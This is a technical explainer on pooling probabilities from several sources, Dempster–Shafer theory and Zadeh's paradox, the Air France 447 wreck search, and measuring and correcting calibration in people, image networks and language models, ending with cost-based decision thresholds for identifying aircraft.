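Covariance intersection is a special case of logarithmic pooling, as Koliander and colleagues note. Pooling rules take in only the sources' probabilities and a set of weights that add up to one. A linear pool averages the probabilities:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂

With two hypotheses, a logarithmic pool averages the log-odds. Suppose one station gives a 1% probability that the aircraft is hostile and another gives 61%. With equal weights, the linear pool gives 31% and the logarithmic pool gives 11%.

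The logarithmic pool is lower because 1% is much further from even odds than 61% is. If one source reports 0%, the logarithmic pool is zero whatever the others report. A single 0% doesn't force the linear pool to zero, so the linear pool suits cases where one source is probably mistaken and nobody knows which.

However, the linear pool gives different results depending on whether probabilities are pooled before or after updating by Bayes' rule. Suppose both stations receive a new signal with a likelihood ratio of 4. The linear pool gives 64% if they pool first and then update, but 45% if they update first and then pool. The logarithmic pool gives 33% in either order.

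Neither pool can give a probability more extreme than the most extreme report. If both stations report 61%, both pools give 61%. That is right if the stations used the same evidence, but if they started from the same 2% prior and their evidence is conditionally independent, the right answer is 99%. The two reports alone can't show which case applies.

The supra-Bayesian method treats the reports themselves as data. The analyst estimates how often sources like these would produce such reports if the aircraft were hostile, and how often if it were not. Suppose past records show that both stations reported 60% or more for 40% of hostile aircraft and for 1% of the others. The likelihood ratio of the pair of reports is then 40, which raises the probability that the aircraft is hostile from the base rate of 2% to 45%. Because the ratio comes from records of both stations' reports together, it already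 reflects the overlap between the stations and their overconfidence. An analyst could treat a person's reports in the same way.

The records are hard to get. Only about 20 of 1,000 past contacts would be hostile, so the 40% would be based on 8 aircraft. Koliander and colleagues note that most early work on the method instead assumed that the sources' errors had a joint Gaussian distribution with a known covariance, but the covariance is often unknown. They conclude that no pooling rule is best in every situation and that different rules can give very different results.

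### Dempster–Shafer theory

All the methods so far require each source to give a probability to every hypothesis, even those on which it has little evidence. Dempster–Shafer theory, which grew out of work by the statistician Arthur Dempster in the 1960s, drops this requirement. Shafer, its other founder, counts among its attractions that it can represent ignorance by giving zero belief to both sides of a question (Shafer, 2016, *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*).

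Shafer (2016), in *Probability judgement*, gives the example of a witness who is 90% likely to be reliable and says that a tree limb fell on a car. This testimony justifies a degree of belief of 0.9 that a limb fell, but not 0.1 that none did, because an unreliable witness may still happen to be right. The remaining 0.1 is assigned to neither possibility. If a second, independent witness of the same quality says the same thing, the chance that both are unreliable is 0.1 × 0.1, so the degree of belief that a limb fell rises to 0.99.

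In general, a source divides a total "mass" of 1 among sets of hypotheses. Suppose the receiver picks up a radar that only hostile and neutral aircraft carry, and this report is 80% reliable. A distant observer reports a military jet, which means hostile or friendly, and is 70% reliable. Dempster's rule multiplies the masses and gives each product to the hypotheses that the two reports have in common:

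| | Observer reliable (0.7) | Observer unreliable (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| **Receiver reliable (0.8)** | Hostile: 0.56 | Hostile or neutral: 0.24 |
| **Receiver unreliable (0.2)** | Hostile or friendly: 0.14 | Any of the three: 0.06 |

The belief in "hostile" is the mass that specifically supports it, 0.56. Its plausibility is all the mass compatible with it, 1. The gap of 0.44 shows how much the evidence leaves undecided, which a single probability would not show.

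Some users treat belief and plausibility as lower and upper bounds on an unknown probability, which Shafer regards as a different theory. Smets (2000), who developed his own version, blames most of the confusion in the field on calling several such models by the same name.

Dempster's rule requires the bodies of evidence to be distinct, so it does not solve the problem of shared errors. Critics objected that the theory of belief functions gave no definition of independence, whereas probability theory does. Shafer answers that Bayesians also have to judge whether their evidence is independent before using their formulas. In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, he describes both approaches as analogies between someone's evidence and a game of chance. On this view, an analyst should choose whichever analogy fits better.

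### Zadeh's example

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh raised the best-known objection to Dempster's rule in 1979. In his example, two doctors examine a patient who has meningitis, concussion or a brain tumour. One gives meningitis 99% and a tumour 1%, and the other gives concussion 99% and a tumour 1%. A tumour is the only diagnosis that both allow, with a product of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the other 0.9999 of the mass as conflict and divides what is left by 1 − 0.9999, so the combined result gives a tumour 100%.

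The answer would be the same if each doctor had given the tumour a 10% probability, as in Dezert, Tchamova and Han's *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*.

Defenders reply that the inputs are at fault. As *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap--Dunn logic* (2022) explains, the rule treats the doctors as infallible. The first doctor gave concussion 0%, which, taken literally, means the patient cannot have it. The second doctor rules out meningitis in the same way, which leaves only the tumour.

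A Bayesian who took the doctors' figures at face value would get the same result. Dezert notes that his Bayesian rule coincides with Dempster's when the hypotheses start out equally probable and the sources supply ordinary probabilities. So the example shows a problem with assigning zero probability under any rule that multiplies the sources' figures, not only in Dempster–Shafer theory.

The standard remedy is to discount each source by moving part of its mass to "any of these". If 1% of each doctor's mass is moved, the result for the tumour falls from 100% to 1.5%, and meningitis and concussion get 49% each. *Zadeh Example*, a worked example in statistical software, works through a similar reply by the researcher Rolf Haenni and gets about 49.5% each for meningitis and concussion and 1% for the tumour.

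Critics have not accepted this. *DSmT*, which promotes a rival theory, objects that Haenni solved a modified problem and left the original one open. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* argues that there is no theoretical way to tell beforehand whether the rule's result can be trusted, and that discounting cannot fix every case. This is a fair practical point, since a system has to set its discounts before it is clear which sources will clash. Daniel, who works on belief functions himself, adds that users often cannot verify that their inputs are independent and reliable.

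Other rules keep the conflict instead of discarding it. One moves the 0.9999 to "any of these", as though the doctors had provided almost no information. Smets's version, which *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) describes, leaves that amount unassigned, on the assumption that the true answer may not be on the list. This is a useful warning for an operator, because when two good sensors flatly contradict each other, one may be broken, they may be looking at different aircraft, or the aircraft may be of a type that nobody listed.

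Dezert and colleagues tried to settle the matter with an electronic circuit. Each doctor is represented by a branch that sends current through three lamps, one for each diagnosis, in proportion to the doctor's belief in it. With both branches on, the lamps receive about 45%, 45% and 10% of the current. The team concludes that nature contradicts Dempster's rule. But the circuit adds the currents of the two branches, so it was bound to produce an average, and its output is weak evidence about how to combine diagnoses. The argument continues, and *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) offers another solution, based on possibility theory.

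### The search for Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic with 228 people on board. The aircraft had last reported its position about four minutes before its messages stopped, so the French accident investigators, the BEA, calculated that it lay within 40 nautical miles of that position. Four searches failed to find the wreck: one by aircraft and ship for floating debris, one that listened for the locator beacons on the two flight recorders, and two with sonar. In July 2010 the BEA asked a team of analysts for a probability map that used all the evidence. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe how they made the map in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*.

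The analysts started with three scenarios. The first spread the probability evenly over the circle. The second used nine earlier accidents in which pilots lost control at cruising height, all of which ended within 20 nautical miles of where the trouble began. The third started from where searchers had found bodies and used winds and currents to estimate where those bodies had been at the time of the crash. After talking to the BEA, the analysts gave the scenarios weights of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, with less for the third because the currents were so uncertain.

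This is a linear pool with weights set by judgement. Stone and colleagues later thought they should have multiplied the average of the first two maps by the third. The drift of the bodies was evidence about where the aircraft had crashed, whatever the cause, so it was not an alternative to the other scenarios.

A separate group had already used the drift of bodies and debris to draw a rectangle that was supposed to contain the wreck with 95% probability. The group averaged many backward drift paths, but these all depended on estimates of the same currents, and averaging cannot remove an error they share. The 2010 sonar search began in the rectangle and found nothing. In *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*, Stone (2014) notes that his team's drift map, which allowed for more uncertainty in the currents, gave the rectangle a very low probability.

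The analysts then reduced the probability of each location according to how likely the failed searches would have been to find something there. For the air search, they first treated each leg of each flight as an independent chance to spot debris. Under that assumption, finding nothing for almost six days seemed too unlikely to believe, so they assumed a 70% probability that some unknown problem had made all the flights ineffective.

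The beacons raised the same problem. From earlier crashes, the analysts estimated that each beacon had an 80% chance of surviving, and that the ships had a 90% chance of hearing a working beacon within 1,730 m. If the beacons survive or fail independently, the chance of hearing at least one is

0.99 × 0.8² + 0.9 × (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.92

But the beacons might have been mounted so close together that one impact would destroy both or neither. In that case, the chance is only 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The analysts gave this second case a weight of 75% and arrived at 0.77.

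Suppose an area had a 50% probability before the ships passed over it and heard nothing. If the beacons are assumed to fail independently, its probability falls to 7%. With the analysts' detection probability of 0.77, it falls to 19%. If both beacons had failed, the silence gives no evidence about the area, and its probability stays at 50%.

The analysts doubted the beacons enough to draw a second map, which assumed that both had failed. In April 2011, one week into a new search, a team found the wreck near the centre of the circle, in an area that the ships had already covered. The BEA later connected one recovered beacon to a fully charged battery, and the beacon made no sound.

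It is not clear how much each map contributed to the success. Stone and colleagues report that the BEA planned the 2011 search with the first map, but they show the wreck in an area of high probability on the second. One success is also not enough to show that weights of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30 were right.

Stone now thinks a single calculation covering both the wreck's location and the state of the beacons would have been better than two maps. It would have shown how much the silence raised the probability that the beacons had failed. For the 50% area above, that probability rises from 16% to 26%.

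It would also have handled repeated passes correctly. Stone and colleagues describe multiplying a location's probability of escaping detection by 0.23 for each search path within range, so two paths would reduce it to 0.05. But if the crash had destroyed both beacons, further passes would also have detected nothing. On the analysts' own figures, the chance of that was 0.16, so the probability of escaping detection should never fall below that.

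Welsh (2014), *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, notes that if the analysts had taken the beacon search as proof that the wreck was not in the area it covered, they would have given that area a probability of zero. The new search would then have missed the wreck.

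## Testing whether stated probabilities are calibrated

The search for Air France 447 had one outcome, and a single outcome cannot show whether a probability was right. If the console shows an 89% probability that an aircraft is hostile and it turns out to be an airliner, the probability may still have been right, because about 11 in every 100 aircraft given that figure should not be hostile. Testing calibration requires many reports and a record of what each aircraft was.

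Stated probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies. For example, of the aircraft given an 89% probability of being hostile, about 89% are hostile. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to cases that turn out true than to cases that turn out false.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to discriminate between cases, or the reverse. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 aircraft are hostile. An operator who reports 2% for every aircraft is perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use his reports to choose which ones to inspect. If he instead reported 60% for each hostile aircraft and 50% for each of the others, he would discriminate perfectly but be badly calibrated, since none of the aircraft at 50% would be hostile. Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. Someone who knows this operator's habits can read "60%" as hostile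 and "50%" as not hostile, but a constant 2% gives no way to tell the aircraft apart.

US seasonal weather forecasts for 1995–98 were a milder case of discrimination without calibration. The forecasters used 1961–90 as their baseline, but 1995–98 was warmer and wetter, so their probabilities were poorly calibrated. Warm seasons were still more common when the forecasters had given them a higher probability.

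### The reliability diagram and the Brier score

Suppose a forecaster has made 200 forecasts:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Came true | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 70 | 0.7 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 20 | 0.2 |

A reliability diagram plots observed frequency against stated probability. If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Here the point for 0.2 is on the diagonal but the point for 0.9 is well below it, so the forecaster is overconfident about the events she thinks are likely. If the forecasts take many different values, the analyst first groups similar ones into bins.

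The diagram should also show how many forecasts each point contains. If 100 forecasts at 0.9 are calibrated, about 84 to 96 of them will usually come true, so chance is very unlikely to explain only 70 coming true. With only 10 forecasts at 0.9, a calibrated forecaster would still see 7 or fewer come true about 7% of the time.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, sums up a set of forecasts in one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. For the forecasts at 0.9 the average is

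0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.25

and for the forecasts at 0.2 it is 0.16. The two groups are the same size, so the Brier score is 0.205.

This number mixes calibration with discrimination, but it can be split. Call the stated probability in a bin p and the observed frequency q. The average score in the bin is

q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is the calibration error. The second is what remains even if the forecaster states the observed frequency exactly. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives the remaining step, which averages over the bins and splits the second term again. With w for a bin's share of the forecasts and ȳ for the overall frequency of the event,

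Brier score = Σw(p − q)² − Σw(q − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

The meteorologist Allan Murphy published this decomposition in 1973 and named the three terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty. For the 200 forecasts, the overall frequency is 90/200 = 0.45, and

- reliability = 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.7)² + 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.2)² = 0.02
- resolution = 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.45)² + 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.45)² = 0.0625
- uncertainty = 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475

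and 0.02 − 0.0625 + 0.2475 = 0.205, as before. The name "reliability" is confusing, because a forecaster wants this term to be small. Resolution, which measures discrimination, should be large.

The uncertainty term depends only on the events. It equals the score of someone who states the overall frequency every time, so *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) uses it as a benchmark and counts forecasts as useful if their resolution is larger than their reliability term. This forecaster's resolution far exceeds it. If she said 0.7 instead of 0.9, her score would improve to 0.185.

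Because of this benchmark, Brier scores from different sets of events are hard to compare. An operator who reports 2% for every contact scores 0.0196, which looks excellent but takes no skill. An operator who uses the query from the earlier sections, reporting 16% for contacts that don't answer and 0.1% for those that do, improves the score only to 0.0169.

Under this formula, a forecaster who believes the probability is q but states p expects a Brier score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). This is lowest when p = q, so forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

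### The logarithmic score

The other common proper scoring rule is the logarithmic score, the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 0.9 scores −ln 0.9 = 0.11 if the event happens and −ln 0.1 = 2.30 if it doesn't. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that every proper scoring rule splits into the same three terms. For the 200 forecasts:

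| | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.020 | 0.077 |
| Resolution | 0.0625 | 0.133 |
| Uncertainty | 0.2475 | 0.688 |
| Score | 0.205 | 0.632 |

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most on forecasts near 0 and 1. Suppose an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another 0.01%. Their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.98 and 1.00, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. Someone who gave the event 0% gets an infinite logarithmic score, which no later success can offset, just as no evidence can raise a prior of zero in Bayes' rule. The logarithmic score is the better test for rare and dangerous events, where the difference between 1% and 0.01% matters a great deal.

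### Expected calibration error

Papers on machine learning usually report the expected calibration error (ECE), the average distance between stated probability and observed frequency, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. For the 200 forecasts, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

ECE measures only calibration. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a language model has an ECE of zero if it states its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Such a model gives its right and wrong answers the same confidence, so an ECE should appear next to a measure of discrimination or a proper score.

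The ECE also depends on the bins. Suppose that 40 of the forecasts at 0.2 had come true, not 20. The ECE is then 0.20 with separate bins but zero with one wide bin, because the average forecast and the overall frequency are both 0.55 and the two errors cancel out. Narrow bins avoid this but contain few forecasts each, so their frequencies are noisy. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) reports that the best number of bins grows with the sample size. According to *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024), it grows only as the cube root of the sample size, so it doubles when there are eight times as many forecasts.

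The choice of bins affects the measured expected calibration error (ECE). In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), the ECE of the language model GPT-5.2 on a standard knowledge test changed by up to about 13% of its value between 10 and 20 bins. The model gave most of its answers a confidence of 90, 95 or 100, so a small shift in a bin boundary moved many answers into a different bin. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) reports that without extra assumptions, no method can guarantee a good estimate of the squared version of ECE.

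Chance alone also produces some ECE, because random deviations in either direction count as errors. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) had language models estimate success rates on three cybersecurity benchmarks and calculated how much ECE a perfectly calibrated model would show by chance. When each rate was based on 40 tasks, the upper limit was 3.7 to 4.8 percentage points, and no model's error could be distinguished from chance. When each rate was based on 1,507 tasks, the limit was at most 0.6 points, and the models' errors of 2.1 to 4.5 points clearly exceeded it.

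### Recalibration

An analyst who knows how a source's probabilities err can correct them. Three common methods estimate the correction from past forecasts with known outcomes. These forecasts must be for cases the source was not trained on, because a model is usually more accurate on its training data than on new data.

**Temperature scaling** divides the log-odds by a single number T. A T above 1 pulls probabilities towards 50%, and a T below 1 pushes them away from it. With more than two classes, T divides the network's score for each class, which leaves the order of the classes unchanged.

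**Platt scaling** multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another, so it can also correct a source whose probabilities are consistently too high or too low. Temperature scaling is the special case in which the added number is zero (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, 2026).

**Isotonic regression** replaces the stated probabilities with values from a step function that never decreases. Where a higher stated probability has a lower observed frequency, it merges the neighbouring groups and assigns them their average observed frequency.

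On the 200 forecasts, choosing the numbers that give the best logarithmic score produces:

| | Fitted values | 0.9 becomes | 0.2 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | T = 1.8 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Platt scaling | multiply by 0.62, subtract 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Isotonic regression | two steps | 0.70 | 0.20 |

Temperature scaling uses one number to adjust both groups, so it spoils the forecasts at 0.2, which were already right. But because it estimates only one number, it needs the least data. Platt scaling estimates two numbers and needs somewhat more data, including enough cases of both outcomes to estimate the second number. Isotonic regression can follow a calibration curve of any rising shape, but it estimates each step from the cases that fall on it. If a step covers 20 cases and the true frequency is 20%, the estimate will typically be off by about 9 percentage points.

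None of these methods can improve discrimination, since they do not reverse the order of any two forecasts. They also do not find the cause of the error. If reports keep circulating through a network and the operator's computer counts them twice, recalibration can lower the resulting probabilities on average, but doesn't show which ones were affected by the double counting.

### Changed conditions and rare events

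A correction relies on future cases resembling the ones it was derived from. The simplest way this can fail is that the base rate changes, for example when moving from a sector where 1 contact in 50 is hostile to one where 1 in 1,000 is. If nothing else has changed, the fix is to subtract 3.0 from the log-odds of every reported probability, because that is the difference between the log-odds of the two base rates.

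If the sensors' behaviour changes, no single adjustment is enough. When a crowded sky causes more false matches, the probabilities in reports that include a match become too high, while those in reports without one become slightly too low. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), about language models that grade other models' work, treats such changes as separate hypotheses, each with its own correction and assumptions.

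Experiments on image recognition show that a correction may help little after such a change, or may even do harm. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) fitted temperature scaling to clear satellite images and then tested the networks on cloudy ones. Under fairly heavy cloud, the ECE was 0.400 before the correction and 0.403 after it. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested networks on photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage. At the most severe level, temperature scaling increased the ECE of one network, EVA, by 0.034.

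For the largest of these comparisons, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks with realistic changes, such as a new hospital scanner. Mixing a small number of unrelated images into the calibration data made a single network's corrected probabilities better calibrated under these changes. Combining several networks also helped. Methods designed for changed conditions were not necessarily better than the simple ones, and improving calibration under changed conditions often worsened it under the original ones.

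Rare events cause a different problem because they provide very little data for a correction. Of 1,000 contacts at a base rate of 1 in 50, only about six show all three signals, which is too few to tell whether the 89% is right or should be 70%. To collect 100 such contacts, the air force would need to identify about 15,500 aircraft. It also often learns the truth only about the aircraft it inspected, which are not typical of the rest.

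Expected calibration error (ECE) can be low even for poor forecasts when the event is rare. If 2% of contacts are hostile, an operator who reports 0% for every contact has an ECE of only 0.02 but misses every hostile aircraft. For rare events, examining the few high forecasts separately or using the logarithmic score is more informative.

### The calibration record of people

Weather forecasters have the best reputation for calibration. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from US programmes that forecasters can state reliable probabilities for rain and temperature. The next-day rain forecasts they studied had an average Brier score of 0.13. *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts* found that rain forecasts from the US National Weather Service were relatively well calibrated but somewhat lacking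 in discrimination. Weather forecasters work under unusually good conditions, because they make similar forecasts every day and learn the outcomes within a day or so.

Physicians do much worse in surveys. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, practitioners read descriptions of common cases and overestimated the probability of disease by a factor of 2 to 10 compared with the scientific evidence. AuntMinnie's *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says* lists some of the attending physicians' estimates:

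| | Physicians' estimate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia after a positive X-ray | 95% | 46–65% |
| Pneumonia after a negative X-ray | 50% | 10–19% |
| Breast cancer after a positive mammogram | 50% | 3–9% |

Most of the error was already in the estimates made before the test result, as it was for the 414 physicians in *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*. Their median estimate of the probability of breast cancer before any test was 10%, while the evidence supported 0.2%.

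These surveys compare answers about imaginary patients with published rates rather than real patients' outcomes, so they do not strictly test calibration. In *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (2009) followed physicians treating real patients who might have pneumonia. These physicians also overestimated the probability of pneumonia, but they were sensitive to differences in how well symptoms predicted it. They were therefore poorly calibrated but showed at least some discrimination, and poor calibration is easier to correct than poor discrimination.

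Some of the excess may also come from how the question is asked. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* suggests that a physician who states 50% may be including the harm of missing a disease, and so reporting how strongly they would want to act. This is plausible because nearly all the errors are in the cautious direction, but it remains a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, asking about the probability and the harm separately would remove part of the error.

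The most detailed evidence on training comes from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 volunteers made on 344 questions over three years. One question was whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by a given date. On average, the volunteers gave a probability of 65.4% to the outcome they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time. This gap of 2.1 percentage points is smaller than the gap of about 9 points in earlier studies, most of which did not involve forecasting.

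The gap between stated probabilities and outcomes was widest at the top of the scale. Forecasts at 95% came true 90% of the time, but those at 100% came true only 84% of the time. Forecasts at 100% made up 7.8% of the total, and because some of them were wrong, the volunteers as a group would have had an infinite logarithmic score.

Moore and colleagues randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of about 15, with or without an hour of training. The training covered base rates, averaging several opinions and the danger of overconfidence.

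| | Confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Training helped mainly by lowering forecasters' confidence, while working in teams helped mainly by raising their accuracy. The benefits of training lasted through the forecasting year. In earlier laboratory studies, including one with 22 practice sessions of an hour each, they had faded and hardly carried over to other tasks.

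The effect of feedback is less clear, because all the volunteers regularly saw their Brier scores and there was no group without feedback for comparison. People with three years of experience were no better calibrated than people with one, which counts against the idea that feedback slowly teaches calibration. Feedback may still have helped the volunteers remember their training, as Moore and colleagues suspect. The volunteers were also unusually well educated and keen, and a quarter had doctorates.

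The volunteers' average Brier score in the last week of each question was 0.14, close to the weather forecasters' 0.13. Moore and colleagues take this as a sign that the volunteers' calibration rivalled the forecasters'. The percentages above are better evidence for that, because the two scores came from different events with different levels of uncertainty.

### The calibration record of algorithms

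Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that the image-recognition networks of the time were overconfident. Later studies confirmed this, and for years it was the standard finding about neural networks. Temperature scaling removed most of the overconfidence on data similar to the training data. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025), for example, reports that it cut the ECE of ResNet-50, a network from that period, from 4.16% to 1.14% on a set of small photographs.

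Hekler and colleagues found that newer image networks are underconfident rather than overconfident. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time, but its stated confidence was too low, giving an ECE of 0.094. The older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer.

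The newer networks were better calibrated on damaged photographs than on undamaged ones. They had been underconfident, and damage lowers accuracy more than it lowers confidence, so their accuracy moved closer to their confidence. The older networks were already overconfident and became extremely overconfident. Hekler and colleagues got a different ranking of the network types on medical images, so a user cannot infer how a network will behave on X-rays from how it behaves on ordinary photographs.

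Language models can state a probability in words when asked. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models from 2024 and 2025 several sets of questions. Their confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%. The models were overconfident on hard logic puzzles and mostly underconfident on easy science questions, a pattern psychologists have long known in people as the hard–easy effect.

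Michael and colleagues varied the difficulty of a question without changing its subject. They asked the models to guess the age at which a person of a given sex and current age would die, and to state the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. The correct probabilities came from US life tables. The models stated higher probabilities for wider margins, but the increase was much too small. For guesses within one year, they stated 34.2% on average when the correct figure was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, they stated 80.5% when it was 92.0%.

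Models that reason at length before answering did much better on this task than ordinary chat models. Their expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.037, compared with 0.150, and their stated confidence correlated more strongly with the true probability (0.94, compared with 0.48). The models may have seen the life tables in training, so the result might not carry over to questions without a published answer.

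ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models, some from early 2026, on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Brier scores ranged from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, which is what someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% would expect.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat a low Brier score as good calibration, but the score also reflects how many answers were right and how well the model told right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, so stating 82.7% for every answer would already have given it a score of 0.143. A human volunteer, working with internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105 with only 70.5% correct. For that accuracy the constant forecast scores 0.208. The volunteer therefore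 gained much more from knowing which answers to doubt, although one person says little about people in general.

*Scalable Delphi* reports all three terms of the Brier score for GPT-5.1's estimates on the cybersecurity benchmarks: reliability 0.006, resolution 0.040 and uncertainty 0.163, which give a score of 0.129. Perfect recalibration would improve the score by only 0.006. Any further improvement would have to come from better distinguishing the tasks that succeed from those that fail.

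Forecasting real events is harder. On 300 prediction-market questions in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.227, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. If no more than 35% of the questions had resolved "yes", giving the actual share as the answer every time would have done at least as well as the model. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), written by the developers of a specialised system, claims that the system performs indistinguishably from superforecasters, the most accurate people in the tournament that Moore and colleagues studied. No independent researchers appear to have confirmed this.

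The confidence that small language models state is often not useful. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that report nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Recalibration could lower the stated confidence to match the models' average accuracy, but it could not separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

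*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of whether an answer was correct in the internal activity of the language models it examined. This signal was almost unrelated to the confidence the models stated. Adjusting the internal activity so that the stated confidence followed the signal improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. This adjustment requires access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial systems do not have.

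## Choosing the probability at which to act

Even a well-calibrated probability doesn't tell the operator what to do. If the operator fires on an aircraft that is not hostile, the decision is a false alarm. If the operator holds fire and the aircraft is hostile, it is a miss. Call the costs of these errors C_FA and C_miss, and the probability that the aircraft is hostile p. Firing then costs (1 − p) × C_FA on average, and holding fire costs p × C_miss. Firing is the cheaper choice when

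p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

The fraction on the right is the decision threshold. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so nobody has to estimate either cost on its own.

| Cost of a false alarm | Threshold | At 89% | At 61% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times a miss | 95% | Don't act | Don't act |
| 4 times a miss | 80% | Act | Don't act |
| Same as a miss | 50% | Act | Act |
| One-twentieth of a miss | 5% | Act | Act |

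The 89% estimate came from treating the three signals as independent, and the 61% estimate from allowing for the tracker error that two of them share. If a false alarm is 4 times as bad as a miss, firing is justified only above 80%, so the operator would fire on the first estimate but not on the second.

The bottom row suits actions that do little harm if they prove unnecessary, such as sending a fighter to look. The 16% probability after the unanswered query is enough to justify that, although the aircraft is probably not hostile. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a civilian example in which a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

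Each cost is the difference in payoff between the right decision and the wrong one. In Elkan's example, refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, and refusing a legitimate one loses it $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount. For a $50 payment, C_FA is 20 + 1 = $21 and C_miss is 20 + 50 = $70, so the bank should refuse if the probability of fraud is above 23%. For a $2,000 payment, the threshold is 3%. An air-defence threshold can likewise depend on what the aircraft is approaching.

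The cost ratio is easy to confuse with the threshold. In an example from the documentation of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, missing a bad borrower costs 5 times as much as rejecting a good one. The documentation cites Elkan's formula and gives the threshold as 1/5, but the formula gives 1/(1 + 5) = 1/6, which corresponds to odds of 1 to 5. The documentation correctly adds that using the formula requires a calibrated model and representative data.

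### More than two responses

Military systems usually offer more choices than "hostile" and "not hostile". Bodenmüller's system has a loss table with a value for each combination of decision and true class. The system weights these losses by the posterior probabilities and proposes the decision with the lowest expected loss.

Ralston (1999), in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, works through a case with five designations and made-up costs. His thresholds are likelihood ratios for a sky in which 90% of aircraft are friendly. Dividing them by the 9 to 1 odds of a friend gives the equivalent probabilities:

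| Designation | Likelihood ratio | Probability of hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | Above 81 | Above 90% |
| Unknown, assume enemy | 6.3 to 81 | 41% to 90% |
| Unknown, evaluated | 1.8 to 6.3 | 17% to 41% |
| Unknown, assume friend | 0.9 to 1.8 | 9% to 17% |
| Friend | Below 0.9 | Below 9% |

With these costs, the unidentified aircraft would be classified as "assume friend" after the unanswered query and "assume enemy" after all three signals, just short of "hostile". Generally, only a "hostile" classification leads directly to an attack.

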